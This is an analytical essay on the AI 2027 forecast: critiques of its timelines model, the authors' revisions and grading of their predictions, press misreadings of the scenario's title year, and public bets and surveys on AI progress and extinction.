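Titotal objected to more than the model's bugs. He said that physicists want a model to have a strong theoretical justification or match existing data before they act on it, and that this one did neither. He didn't object to rough models as an exercise, but he didn't want people to base their lives on a "shoddy toy model" attached to a short story. He recommended plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty and declined to give his own forecast.

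The AI Futures Project replied that people who won't use a model still have to make decisions, and will rely on their intuition instead. A student who ignores AI when deciding whether to go to law school, for example, is in effect assuming that AGI is far away. The team considers "vibes+modeling" better than vibes alone. It also compares its work to war games about Taiwan, which can't predict a war but leave officers better prepared for one.

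The student does need some estimate, but a model won't necessarily improve the one she has. If she would skip law school at a 55% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 but go at 30%, the original model's errors would have changed her career. One EA Forum commenter gave two examples of models he thought were worse than none. The economist Paul Samuelson predicted that the Soviet economy would overtake America's, and politicians in Europe used an influential paper on government debt, which contained a spreadsheet error, to argue for austerity. In both cases people probably trusted a number more than they would have trusted a hunch.

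Gregory Lewis, who had defended Carlsmith's method of multiplying steps, thought titotal had offered an alternative after all. A decision-maker could use many rough models, including some in which progress slows or stops, and give the AI 2027 model very little weight. This seems the most practical suggestion in the argument, because it keeps what is useful in modelling and no single bug can move the answer by two years.

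Another EA Forum writer, who admired the critique, thought titotal was worried about the wrong people, because far more people ignore AI than overreact to it. He said those who had changed their plans had mostly done modest things, such as saving less or putting off having children, which he considered fair hedges. (Saving less is easy to reverse, but putting off children for several years may not be.) He also doubted that robust plans always exist, because the best AI policy career if advanced AI arrives soon can be a poor one if it arrives late. If he is right, errors in the forecast date also do more harm.

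### Did the model produce the scenario?

Some defenders said that critics had misunderstood what the model was for. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong and helped with AI 2027, compared it to a rough calculation that a writer includes in a blog post to check that an idea isn't crazy. He thought almost no one involved had based their beliefs on the curve-fitting. A commenter replied that most people he had talked to outside AI research were extremely surprised to hear this.

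Kokotajlo thought Habryka undersold the research. He had set the story in 2027 because that was his median, based partly on an early, "handwavy" version of the second method. Later modelling helped move his median to 2028, but by then rewriting the story would have taken too long. The team used the research on computing power directly in the scenario, and he says they would have rewritten it if the timelines model had made 2027 look implausible.

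On either account, the model served mainly as a check on a date the team had already chosen. It was a weak check, because someone who can choose the curve and most of the inputs can make many dates look plausible. A LessWrong user called Thane complained that the inputs seemed tuned to support the team's intuitions, and that the team might as well have drawn the graph by hand. He gave those intuitions some weight because the team members had good records, but he considered them a different kind of evidence from an extrapolated trend. Lifland said he had tried not to tune the inputs but had probably done so to some extent, and he agreed that having so many inputs was a reason to distrust the model.

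The bugs should therefore matter little to readers who believed the forecast because they trusted Kokotajlo's judgement, but readers who were persuaded by the charts and simulations have lost most of their reason to believe it.

The team didn't say prominently in its write-up that the timelines forecast relied on intuition. It did call the scenario a best guess on the website's front page, and the forecast's main chart showed three sets of results, one with a median of 2032. Lifland at first hesitated to add a warning because people outside the rationalist community might then dismiss the work as useless, and he admitted that this could be motivated reasoning. The risk of dismissal was a poor reason to leave the warning out, because those readers were the least able to spot the guesswork themselves. The team has since added a warning that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment".

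### The argument over the word "bad"

Titotal had called the models "bad" in his title. Zvi thanked him for an excellent critique but thought the word was there to lower AI 2027's status among people who would read only the title. The AI safety researcher Neel Nanda defended the word, saying that many people do read only the title and that titotal wanted to tell them a prestigious model didn't deserve its prestige.

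A LessWrong commenter accused Zvi of a double standard, because AI 2027 had used a gripping story and a large publicity campaign to raise the status of short timelines. Stories and publicity work equally well for true and false claims. Habryka answered that dozens or even hundreds of people had commented on drafts before the campaign began, and that AI 2027 had tried unusually hard to be persuasive only if it was right. Someone else suggested that "AI 2027's Graphs Are Made Up And Unjustified" would have been a better title for the critique, since it at least makes a specific claim. Another commenter replied that the critique covered much more than graphs.

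Habryka's defence doesn't cover the timelines model. Lifland estimates that the model got about 5% as much effort as the scenario. The team sent the write-up to everyone who saw the later drafts, but he thinks almost none of them looked at it, and nobody raised titotal's objections.

The economist Tyler Cowen took the critique as proof that people who warn of AI doom should submit their work to formal peer review. Zvi called this absurd, because a knowledgeable critic had just reviewed the model in public and its makers were fixing it. A commenter under his post pointed out that peer review normally comes before publication, and that most people who will ever read AI 2027 read it before anyone had found the mistakes. Journal reviewers might not have run the code, but two outsiders found most of the mistakes for $500 each, and the team could have offered them the same before the launch.

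## How did the AI 2027 authors revise and grade their forecasts?

Fixing the errors in the timelines model moved its median by more than two years, but Kokotajlo and Lifland each also keep a personal forecast that allows for evidence and doubts the model leaves out. In January 2026 the AI Futures Project published a history of both men's median forecasts for when AGI will arrive. It now defines AGI as an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

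| Date | Kokotajlo's median | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | about 2070 | An inference from the 30% chance by 2040 that he gave on Metaculus |
| Early 2020 | about 2050 | The same inference, after he raised that chance to 40% |
| November 2020 | 2030 | None |
| August 2021 | 2029 | None |
| December 2022 | 2027 | None, though he had joined OpenAI that year |
| February 2025 | 2028 | Lifland and Jurkovic's benchmarks-and-gaps argument, and probably slower gains from bigger training runs |
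| August 2025 | end of 2029 | A conversation with the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt |
| November 2025 | 2030 | Progress somewhat slower than in AI 2027 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | None |

| Date | Lifland's median | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2060 | A belief that people in AI lean towards early dates |
| July 2022 | 2050 | Surprising scores on MATH and MMLU |
| January 2024 | 2038 | Forgotten; probably GPT-4 and perhaps Cotra's revision |
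| Mid-2024 | 2035 | Forgotten; at least partly time spent around people with shorter timelines |
| December 2024 | 2032 | Early versions of the timelines model, and high scores on RE-Bench |
| April 2025 | 2031 | The finished timelines model |
| July 2025 | 2033 | Corrections to the model, and evidence that AI tools had slowed programmers down |
| November 2025 | 2035 | Early results from a new model |
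| January 2026 | January 2035 | The new model, with later full automation of coding but faster progress after it |

The oldest dates are rough. Someone who gives AGI a 30% chance by 2040 could have almost any median date after 2040, and Kokotajlo originally gave 2030 as his forecast for a "point of no return", which could come before AGI. His apparent move from 2050 to 2030 within a year may therefore partly reflect a change in what he was forecasting.

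The dates are easier to compare from the end of 2022, when Kokotajlo's median was about four and a half years away. In January 2026, after three more years of AI progress, it was almost five years away. This is what sceptics mean when they say that AGI is always a few years off. Lifland's forecasts don't fit that complaint, since his median went from 39 years away in 2021 to nine.

We can learn little about AI from some of Lifland's changes. The timelines model helped to move his forecast from 2035 to 2031, and corrections to the model helped to move it back. By January 2026 his forecast was almost exactly where it had been in mid-2024, before the model existed. The same research had moved Kokotajlo's forecast later, so the gap between the two men shrank from eight years to three. Their April 2025 forecasts, 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for Lifland, were not independent, because both men were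 relying on the same work.

Lifland deserves credit for publishing reasons as unflattering as "I forget why I updated". Such reasons also show the limits of a history written afterwards, because nobody can now tell how much of his move from 2050 to 2035 came from evidence and how much from the influence of the people around him.

### Grading 2025

AI 2027 makes numerical predictions for specific dates, so the team could check it long before 2027. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) reports how fast each measure advanced relative to the story. A pace of 100% means it advanced as fast as in the story, and 50% means it took twice as long. The overall pace was about 65%.

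Individual forecasts varied widely in accuracy. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the story's $18 billion. Its valuation rose from $300 billion to $500 billion by October 2025, but the story's leading company reached $500 billion in June. One of the largest misses was on the coding test SWE-bench Verified, where the team had expected the best score to rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of the year, but it reached 74.5%.

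The team uses the overall pace to adjust its forecast. In the story, AI fully automates coding around the beginning of 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. Those dates are about 21 and 33 months after publication, so at 65% of the story's pace the two events would come about 32 and 51 months after publication. The table shows the same calculation for the other figures the team reported.

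| Pace | How the team got it | Coding automated | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58% | Lowest average by category | April 2028 | end of 2029 |
| 65% | Headline figure | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| 75% | Mean of single predictions | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 84% | Median of single predictions | May 2027 | July 2028 |

The choice of average moves the first date by almost a year. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which was mostly on pace, so they carry almost half the weight in an average that counts each prediction once. If those seven ran at 100% of the predicted pace and the other eight at 50%, the mean would be 73%. If computing power instead counted as one of five equal categories, with the other four at 50%, the mean would be 60%.

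The team preferred to average by category because it is much less sure about what a given amount of computing power will achieve than about how much computing power companies will buy. That is a good reason, and the choice also gave the team a lower score than it could have claimed.

The time-horizon grade depends on which of the team's forecasts is used. METR's 80% time horizon was advancing at 66% of the pace predicted by the graph on the AI 2027 website, which Lifland had drawn by hand and which contained an error. It was advancing at 104% of the pace in a typical run of the April 2025 model in which the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. On its own, the first figure would delay the predicted automation of coding to late 2027, and the second would bring it forward to December 2026. The graph is the better test of the team's public predictions because readers saw it. The model run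 is more useful for judging the reasoning behind the story, although the model had serious errors of its own.

The team also graded the story's descriptions and found most of them on pace. As the story predicted, AI agents struggled to gain wide use in 2025, while coding agents spread quickly. The race between companies was closer than predicted, with a gap of up to two months instead of three to nine. The team admitted that some other descriptions had been easy to get right because they were already true in April 2025.

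These judgements are more subjective than the numerical ones. AI 2027 predicted that chatbots would no longer produce incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024 without a user's encouragement, and the team couldn't decide whether the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler" counted against that prediction. A commenter asked how the team could grade the gap between companies without naming the leader. The same person had understood the story to mean that a company would keep its best AI to itself for months, but customers in early 2026 seemed to get new coding agents within about a month.

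A pace of 65% still means that AI 2027 overestimated progress in 2025, which was an unusual mistake. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, that AI experts had underestimated it too, and that those who had been too optimistic were mostly leaders of AI companies.

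### Was research speed-up at 17%?

The blog Second Thoughts argued that the 65% figure hid the most important result. AI 2027's central claim is that AI will speed up AI research, and the team had graded this speed-up at only 17% of the predicted pace. Much of the overall score came from measures such as benchmarks and data centres, which the blog's writer considered less relevant to what AI can do in the real world.

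Kokotajlo replied that the team had been harsh on itself. By early 2026, the team believed it had overestimated how much AI was speeding up research when the scenario began. He said the speed-up had since grown at roughly the expected rate, but from a lower starting point.

As a hypothetical example, suppose the team thought AI was making research 1.2 times as fast in April 2025 and expected 1.5 times a year later, but then learned that the true figures were 1.05 and 1.25. The expected growth was 0.3. The speed-up grew by only 0.05 from the original starting point of 1.2, which is 17% of the predicted pace, but by 0.2 from the corrected starting point of 1.05, which is 67%.

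Lifland's explanation was confusing. He wrote that progress was 17% slower than predicted, which would make it 83% of the predicted pace, but in the same comment he explained why the number was "so low". The blog's writer added corrections to the post after hearing from both men.

Kokotajlo's reply answers the claim that the speed-up had almost stopped growing, but it doesn't remove the error. A feedback loop depends on both how much AI is helping now and how fast that help is increasing, so a speed-up that starts lower and grows at the same rate reaches any given level later. Lifland accepted that the change of mind was relevant, and pointed out that nobody can observe the speed-up directly, so the grade compared one educated guess with another.

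A commenter under the post objected more broadly that AI 2027 is two stories, one of fairly normal progress until early 2027 and one of a sudden leap, and that predicting the first correctly is no evidence for the second. "No evidence" is too strong, since slow progress in 2025 and 2026 would have made the leap less likely. But the objection explains why even a perfect grade for 2025 should have changed a sceptic's mind only a little.

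### Earlier dates again in 2026

In April 2026 Kokotajlo and Lifland both moved their forecasts earlier, after previously moving them later. Kokotajlo and colleagues reported that his median for an Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their AGI medians also moved about a year and a half earlier, which would put Kokotajlo's around mid-2029 and Lifland's around mid-2033.

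METR had revised its tests and measured several new AI systems, and the recent fast trend had continued. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Dividing the requirement by three removes about 1.6 doublings, or six months at his new rate. About a third of his revision therefore came from his new opinion of what an Automated Coder would need.

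The team gave a little weight to the views of researchers at AI companies who expected automation even sooner. It argued that if nobody at those companies expected an Automated Coder by 2029, that would be good reason to doubt one would arrive by then, so the fact that some do expect it must be slight evidence that one will.

By August the team preferred to forecast from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. The simple version of this method assumes that uplift minus one doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that the doubling time was five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, so the method forecasts an Automated Coder in May 2028.

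The present uplift is very uncertain. A METR study estimated it at between 1.04 and 1.2, but METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. In a survey, Anthropic's staff gave an average answer of 4. With Kokotajlo's other inputs, raising the starting value from 1.2 to 4 moves the forecast from May 2029 to September 2027.

This method gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date as the time-horizon method and a third method based on company revenue. The agreement struck him and made him somewhat more confident. But he had chosen the inputs for all three, and Lifland and colleagues conceded that they might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. Lifland had seen results from the simple uplift model before setting his own inputs for the full one.

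The August update also changed what the team was forecasting, as its dates now assumed that companies would go as fast as is technically feasible. Earlier documents had implied that the forecasts allowed for government intervention and other slowdowns, but some members had not allowed for them. Plotting the old and new medians on a single chart may therefore make them look slightly more comparable than they are.

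In the same update, the team regraded AI 2027 and estimated that real progress was running at 70–90% of the scenario's pace, with 75% as Kokotajlo's working figure. Progress had probably sped up, but the team had also changed the list of predictions, dropping the old benchmark predictions, including the bad miss on SWE-bench Verified, and the 2025 predictions about computing power. Of the remaining predictions, the one for how much the public cares about AI scored worst, and the team wondered whether it had picked the wrong survey to measure that. China had not merged its AI projects into one national effort, as it does in the story's mid-2026 chapter. The team also doubted that OpenAI and Anthropic had reached the level of security that the story gives its leading company, partly because neither was secure against its own AI agents.

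### November 2026

Less than three months later, the team made its largest revision since AI 2027, saying a Superhuman AI Researcher was likely in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down. Lifland's median had been about 2030 and Kokotajlo's the end of 2028. The team also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

Their main reason was a METR report on Anthropic, for which METR's staff spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing employees. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), reports that the scores of Anthropic's models on an internal index rose by about 15 points a year until October 2025 and by about 29 points a year afterwards. METR estimated that progress was 1.9 times as fast as before, and guessed that AI might account for about 80% of the current acceleration.

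Lifland and colleagues reasoned that if progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI causes 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast. They calculated that this put the real world five months ahead of AI 2027. In February, research speed-up had been the measure on which the scenario looked weakest, at 17%, but it now seemed to be ahead of schedule.

This estimate is much less certain than the change in the forecast suggests. METR said it would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the old pace. With the same 80% share, that gives an AI speed-up between 1.2 and 2.6. Different assumptions about the difficulty of the test questions gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. The index mostly covers tasks whose results are easy to check. According to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, including Anthropic's unreleased models raised the estimate from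 about 1.7 to 1.9.

The 80% figure is even harder to check. METR concluded that extra computing power didn't explain the acceleration, and that a burst of hiring or a research breakthrough might have started it but couldn't have sustained it. But Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure from the public version. Rodriguez notes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR acknowledged how much readers have to rely on its judgement. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that increased spending and other inputs appeared to explain much of the acceleration, so it is unclear how much of it AI caused.

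Even with Kokotajlo's inputs, the team's own model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of 1.7 by November 2026. The team kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate, and in those the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. That date is weakly supported because it relies on the few remaining runs of a model that had just done badly, and the team couldn't confidently explain why the model had done badly. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028, so the team's broad conclusion doesn't depend on the model, though it still depends heavily on METR.

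Zvi had a different criticism of people who made large revisions after the report. He thought they should have moved earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing this sort of acceleration for months. An outsider could reasonably have waited for METR, since the companies profit when people believe their products are improving fast. It is harder to explain why one report should move Lifland's forecast from 2030 to 2027 when he already had the companies' statements and the staff surveys.

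### The story's figures for the end of 2026

The story's predictions for 2026 cannot be fully graded until the year is over, but some of its figures can already be compared with recent data.

OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning about $60 billion a year in the spring, and by the end of July Anthropic alone had passed $65 billion, according to a source cited by Reuters. Reuters also reported in September that OpenAI was trying to raise money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. The time horizons in the table come from Naam's comparison. OpenAI measured a time horizon of 16 minutes on its own staff's tasks, after Naam's adjustments, and Google measured nine minutes. Estimates based on a general capability index were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

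| Measure | AI 2027, end of 2026 | Recent figure |
|---|---|---|
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $55 billion | over $65 billion |
| Leading company's valuation | $2.5 trillion | about $1.4 trillion |
| Speed-up of AI research | 1.9× for software | about 1.7× for all progress |
| Time horizon at 80% success | about three working weeks | six to nine hours |

Revenue passed the target five months early. Valuation is well behind its target, which may be even higher than the team's grading implied, since Lifland later read the story as giving $3 trillion for December. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November, as Zvi mentions in *AI #195*, so anyone will be able to look up its market value at the end of the year.

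The team could describe its speed-up of 1.7 as ahead of the story's 1.9 because the two figures measure different things. The story's figure applies only to software research, while the team's applies to all AI progress, part of which comes from buying more computers. If software accounted for half of progress and AI sped up nothing else, software research would have to be 2.4 times as fast to make overall progress 1.7 times as fast.

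The time horizon suggests the opposite. Three working weeks is about 120 hours, at least thirteen times Naam's estimates. The comparison is rough because METR's tests have become less reliable as tasks get longer. Even so, progress on the time horizon, which AI 2027 used as the basis for its model, now looks behind schedule, and the case for 2027 relies on a different measure.

### The quarrel over the year in the title

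In November 2025 Kokotajlo wrote that progress seemed somewhat slower than in AI 2027 and that he now said "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who had called the scenario fiction when it came out, treated this as a retraction in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*. He wrote that even Kokotajlo now agreed with him that AGI probably wouldn't arrive this decade, and reported that the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan felt misled.

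Kokotajlo's median was 2030, so he gave that close to even odds. Marcus then said AGI would not arrive in 2027 or during Trump's second term, but nothing Kokotajlo had written supported that certainty.

The team released its new model in December, and press coverage followed in January. The *Guardian* reported in its headline that a leading AI expert had delayed his timeline for AI's "possible destruction of humanity". *Inc* wrote that he had predicted the end of humanity in 2027. That was wrong even as a summary of the story, because humanity survives until the 2030s in the ending where AI kills everyone.

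As the news spread, some reports left out the caveats. Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian report based on the *Guardian*'s, does mention that 2027 was a "most likely" date and that other members of the team expected later ones. But the Hungarian site Qubit's *Nem fejlődik elég gyorsan az AI, halasztani kell a világvégét* (2026), roughly "AI isn't developing fast enough, so the end of the world must be postponed", says Kokotajlo had prophesied a peak in 2027 and omits his uncertainty.

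The team objected to the confusion of modes with medians. It also objected that several papers had treated the dates on the model's website as Kokotajlo's, when the site was using Lifland's inputs by default. Lifland expects everything later than Kokotajlo does. The team has since made Kokotajlo's inputs the default.

These corrections are fair. The papers got the size and starting point of the shift wrong, but they were right that the forecasters had pushed their dates back. Since April 2025, Kokotajlo's median had moved about two and a half years later and Lifland's about three and a half.

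Critics partly blame the team for putting a year in the title. *My AI Predictions for 2027*, a LessWrong post, looked forward to gloating over a glass of eggnog at Christmas 2027. A reply pointed out that the scenario's authors all expected AGI later than 2027 too. If someone who cares enough to write a rebuttal can miss this, newspaper readers probably will too.

When Alexander introduced AI 2027 on Astral Codex Ten in April 2025, he answered "Sort of no" to the question of whether the team really thought things would move so fast. He wrote that Kokotajlo's median had already moved to 2028 and that the other team members' medians were later. The team had kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's most likely year and because the date "would be annoying to change". Alexander suggested reading the story as "an 80th percentile fast scenario", one in which AI develops faster than in about four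 out of five possible futures.

Kokotajlo and colleagues gave visitors to the AI 2027 website a different impression by describing the story as their "best guess". Readers will probably take that to mean a chance of around a half, whereas they would take "80th percentile" to mean around a fifth. The website did say that the story was one of many possible futures, but most of the discussion of the date was in a footnote and the research supplements. Kokotajlo and colleagues added the front-page note that distinguishes the mode from the medians on 22 November 2025, more than seven months after publication.

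Lifland recalls in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the story's dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing, so the title suited the forecast at first. The team didn't hide its real forecast, but it put its least representative number in the title. One sentence of explanation under the title in April 2025 would have prevented much of the confusion.

The team still seems to give its forecasts titles that are more confident than the text. It called its November 2026 update "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", but the qualifiers "likely" and "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown" appear only in the text. 凤凰网 was more careful in its headline, writing only that a superhuman AI researcher might arrive the following year.

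## Do bets, prizes and public scoring settle disputes?

When the AI 2027 team graded its own predictions, it decided which ones to count and how to average them. People who bet on a disagreement have to agree on the terms in advance, so neither side can change them later. Rationalists and effective altruists admire people who bet on their disagreements. The economist Bryan Caplan, who is proud of his record in public bets, wrote on Econlib (2016) that intellectuals who refuse to bet on their beliefs are "tricksters, frauds, phonies, eels, and blowhards".

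Betting makes exaggeration expensive. Someone who tells an audience that AGI is 90% likely by 2030, but privately believes 40%, should expect to lose money if she accepts an even bet on it. Betting also forces the two sides to find an event to which they give different probabilities, which is often hard. But one of Caplan's readers pointed out that a cautious person may turn down excellent odds on something she is nearly sure of, because she hates losing. Accepting a bet doesn't reveal much either, since someone who takes an even bet presumably puts the chance above 50% but might believe 51% or 99%.

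### Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

In November 2021 Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, who disagreed about how suddenly AI would take off, looked for a nearer event they also disagreed about. They chose the International Mathematical Olympiad, a six-problem contest for the world's best school pupils. Christiano gave less than an 8% chance that an AI would win gold by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave more than 16%. Christiano (2022) set out the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, with credibility rather than money at stake.

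Yudkowsky gave an AI winning gold a probability of 16%, and Christiano gave it 8%. A reader who had trusted them equally should therefore favour Yudkowsky by 2 to 1 if an AI won gold, and Christiano by 0.92/0.84, or about 1.1 to 1, if none did. Even by Yudkowsky's own forecast, the result would probably favour Christiano, but only slightly.

Christiano also wrote down beforehand how a gold medal would change his mind, which few bettors do. He expected to raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, and his probability of a very sudden takeoff from 30% to 50%. The changes would be smaller if the AI couldn't solve the hardest problems. (He gave only a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest one.)

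In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google each solved all but the hardest of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42, exactly enough for gold. Christiano confirmed that the Manifold prediction market on the bet should resolve "yes". In *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025), Zvi still thought the outcome wasn't very clear-cut, because Christiano had largely been doubting that AI would solve the hardest problem.

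Luck also played a part. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) uses difficulty ratings by the American team's coach, who gave the unsolved problem 50 and the other five 25 or less. Only one other Olympiad since 2000 had five problems that easy. AI systems had already solved harder problems, so Epoch AI thinks the medals mainly showed that the systems had become more reliable. Christiano had warned in 2022 that a machine's chance of gold would depend heavily on which problems came up.

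Both men had thought such a result more likely than the superforecasters in FRI's tournament did, who gave it a 2.3% chance. Alexander Wei, who announced OpenAI's medal, had predicted in 2021 that AI would score only 30% on the much easier MATH benchmark by July 2025.

The medal provided little evidence about the dispute over takeoff. Christiano had explained in advance that the bet mostly tested his intuition about a field he had never worked in. He thought it was weak evidence about whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, because investment in AI theorem-proving had always been low. Yudkowsky had named other events that he thought likelier on Christiano's view than on his own, such as the world economy doubling in four years before the world ends. Christiano was willing to bet on that, but they struggled to find terms that would pay Yudkowsky early enough for the money to matter.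 When the Olympiad question resolved, one commenter admitted to having lost track of the original disagreement.

By then, many other people had already changed their minds. Zvi quotes crowd forecasts whose median date for an AI gold medal moved from 2043 in July 2021 to 2026 in July 2024. In the comments on *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal* (2025), one LessWrong user said the result had obviously been coming and shouldn't change anyone's views. Another replied that a prediction market had been at about 40% just before the announcement. Michael Vassar, who took the other side of the bet in *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*, had asked his opponent how winning such bets could actually change people's minds.

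### An offer to people with short timelines

In April 2022 a LessWrong post claimed there was more than a 30% chance that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years, and urged the leaders of effective altruism to sound the alarm. Barnett and Besiroglu, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, answered by offering to bet up to $1,000 that no more than one of these seven things would happen:

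- AI scores above 80% on every subject in the MMLU exam.
- AI scores above 90% on the MATH benchmark without a calculator.
- AI solves more than 80% of the competition problems in the coding test APPS.
- AI wins gold at the Mathematical Olympiad.
- A company trains a single model with 10³⁰ operations or $1 billion of hardware.
- A robot reliably washes dishes and puts them away at close to human speed.
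- Tesla's self-driving cars make fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles.

They offered a bet at even odds with a deadline at the start of 2026, or at 3 to 1 in their own favour with a 2030 deadline. Two people accepted. The writer of the alarmed post retracted it, praised the bet as a more constructive way to disagree, and wanted to take the 2026 version.

Matthew Barnett said that November that he would probably lose, and conceded in March 2023. Tamay Besiroglu conceded in December 2023, two years before the earlier deadline. Their offer had helped to get a warning withdrawn, and then they lost. They deserve credit for conceding early instead of making their opponents wait.

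The odds had confused the argument from the start. Someone who gives dangerous AI a 30% chance has no reason to take a bet that is worth taking only if she thinks the chance is above 50%, let alone the 75% that the 2030 version required. Barnett and Besiroglu replied that their milestones fell far short of AGI, so anyone who gave AGI 30% should give the milestones much more. That is fair, but it also means that someone who bet against the milestones could lose and still reasonably expect AGI to be decades away.

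Barnett later said the bet was a bad one even for someone with medium or long timelines, because the trend on MMLU already pointed well past 80%. He had also said at the time that he saw a huge gap between AI doing well on benchmarks and AI reshaping the economy. Three years after the concessions began, AI had met the benchmark and mathematics milestones, but not those for the dishwashing robot and the reliable Tesla.

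Both losers changed their minds. Barnett moved to shorter timelines in *Updating my AI timelines*, but in 2025 he still thought 2050 was a reasonable median for explosive economic growth. Jessica Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions* records that Besiroglu now has a bet on the other side, expecting AI to write number theory papers good enough for a leading journal within five years, for at most $100,000 each.

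### Betting on the end of the world

A pessimist who wins a bet on extinction won't be alive to collect. Caplan's solution in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* is that "The optimist prepays the pessimist", who can then spend the money before the predicted end. In January 2017 he paid Yudkowsky $100. Under the terms in Caplan (2017), *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Yudkowsky must repay $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hasn't ended the world by the start of 2030.

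This is a loan that the borrower repays only if people survive. Doubling the money over 13 years means paying about 5.5% interest a year above inflation. If the pessimist had no other way to borrow and could earn nothing on the money, the deal would be fair at a 50% chance of extinction, because she would receive $100 and have a 50% chance of repaying $200.

In 2024 Vasco Grilo, an effective altruist, gave €10,000 to the campaign group PauseAI on behalf of Greg Colbourn, who must pay Grilo €20,000, plus inflation, if he or his heirs are alive at the end of 2027. That works out at about 21% interest a year. In *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, Grilo (2024) put the annual risk of extinction at one in ten million, while Colbourn thought AGI was at most five years away and would then kill everyone with about 90% probability. Commenters told Colbourn that he could do better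 with an ordinary loan. At 10% interest he would owe about €14,200 instead of €20,000, and a bank wouldn't get its money back after extinction either, so the loan would be the better deal however likely he thought extinction was.

Colbourn replied that he couldn't get a bank loan because he had no stable income, and that rates on loans against his cryptocurrency might rise. But his main reason for betting was to show publicly that he took the danger seriously. He also thought that money for PauseAI now was worth far more than twice that amount in 2028. One commenter objected that people who bet for publicity make bets less useful as evidence of what anyone believes. That seems right, because Colbourn would have had reason to accept the bet even if he had thought the chance of extinction was well below 50%.

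The pessimist may also not repay. If she thinks the world is ending, she has good reason to spend the money. If she instead sets aside €20,000 for the repayment, she has less to spend before the end than if she had never bet. Grilo expected Colbourn to pay, and calculated that he needed only 60% of the repayment, on average, to do better than by leaving his money in shares.

If both men are alive in January 2028, that will be weak evidence for Grilo's view. Colbourn said he gave about a 50% chance to never having to pay, so survival will favour Grilo's view by only about 2 to 1. If Colbourn is right and everyone has died, nobody will be able to learn from the result.

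Bets on less final outcomes can take even longer to settle. Under the bet described in Caplan, *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Karnofsky wins $5,000 if AI has drastically changed the world economy, for better or worse, by the end of 2044. Caplan himself will judge whether it has.

### A survey of 421 forecasters

Public scoring can include far more people than betting because it doesn't require two opponents to agree on odds. For its 2025 survey, the website AI Digest recruited 421 forecasters, mainly through X and its newsletter. Half expected machines that do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2030, and 90% expected them by 2040. Three-quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as extinction. Epoch AI compared the respondents' forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results. The last column gives the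 share of their 80% intervals that contained the result, which should be about 80% for well-calibrated forecasters.

| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast | Result | Intervals that held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
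| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 73% |

The benchmark forecasts were good on the whole, but the near-perfect one for FrontierMath was partly luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was about 30% too low before the announcement and about 10% too high after it, and the two errors roughly cancelled out.

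The forecasts were furthest off on revenue. The starting value was out of date, since the three companies were actually earning about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024. But many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling the correct figure gives only $19.2 billion. The forecasters expected unusually fast AI progress, yet they predicted only about half of what the companies earned.

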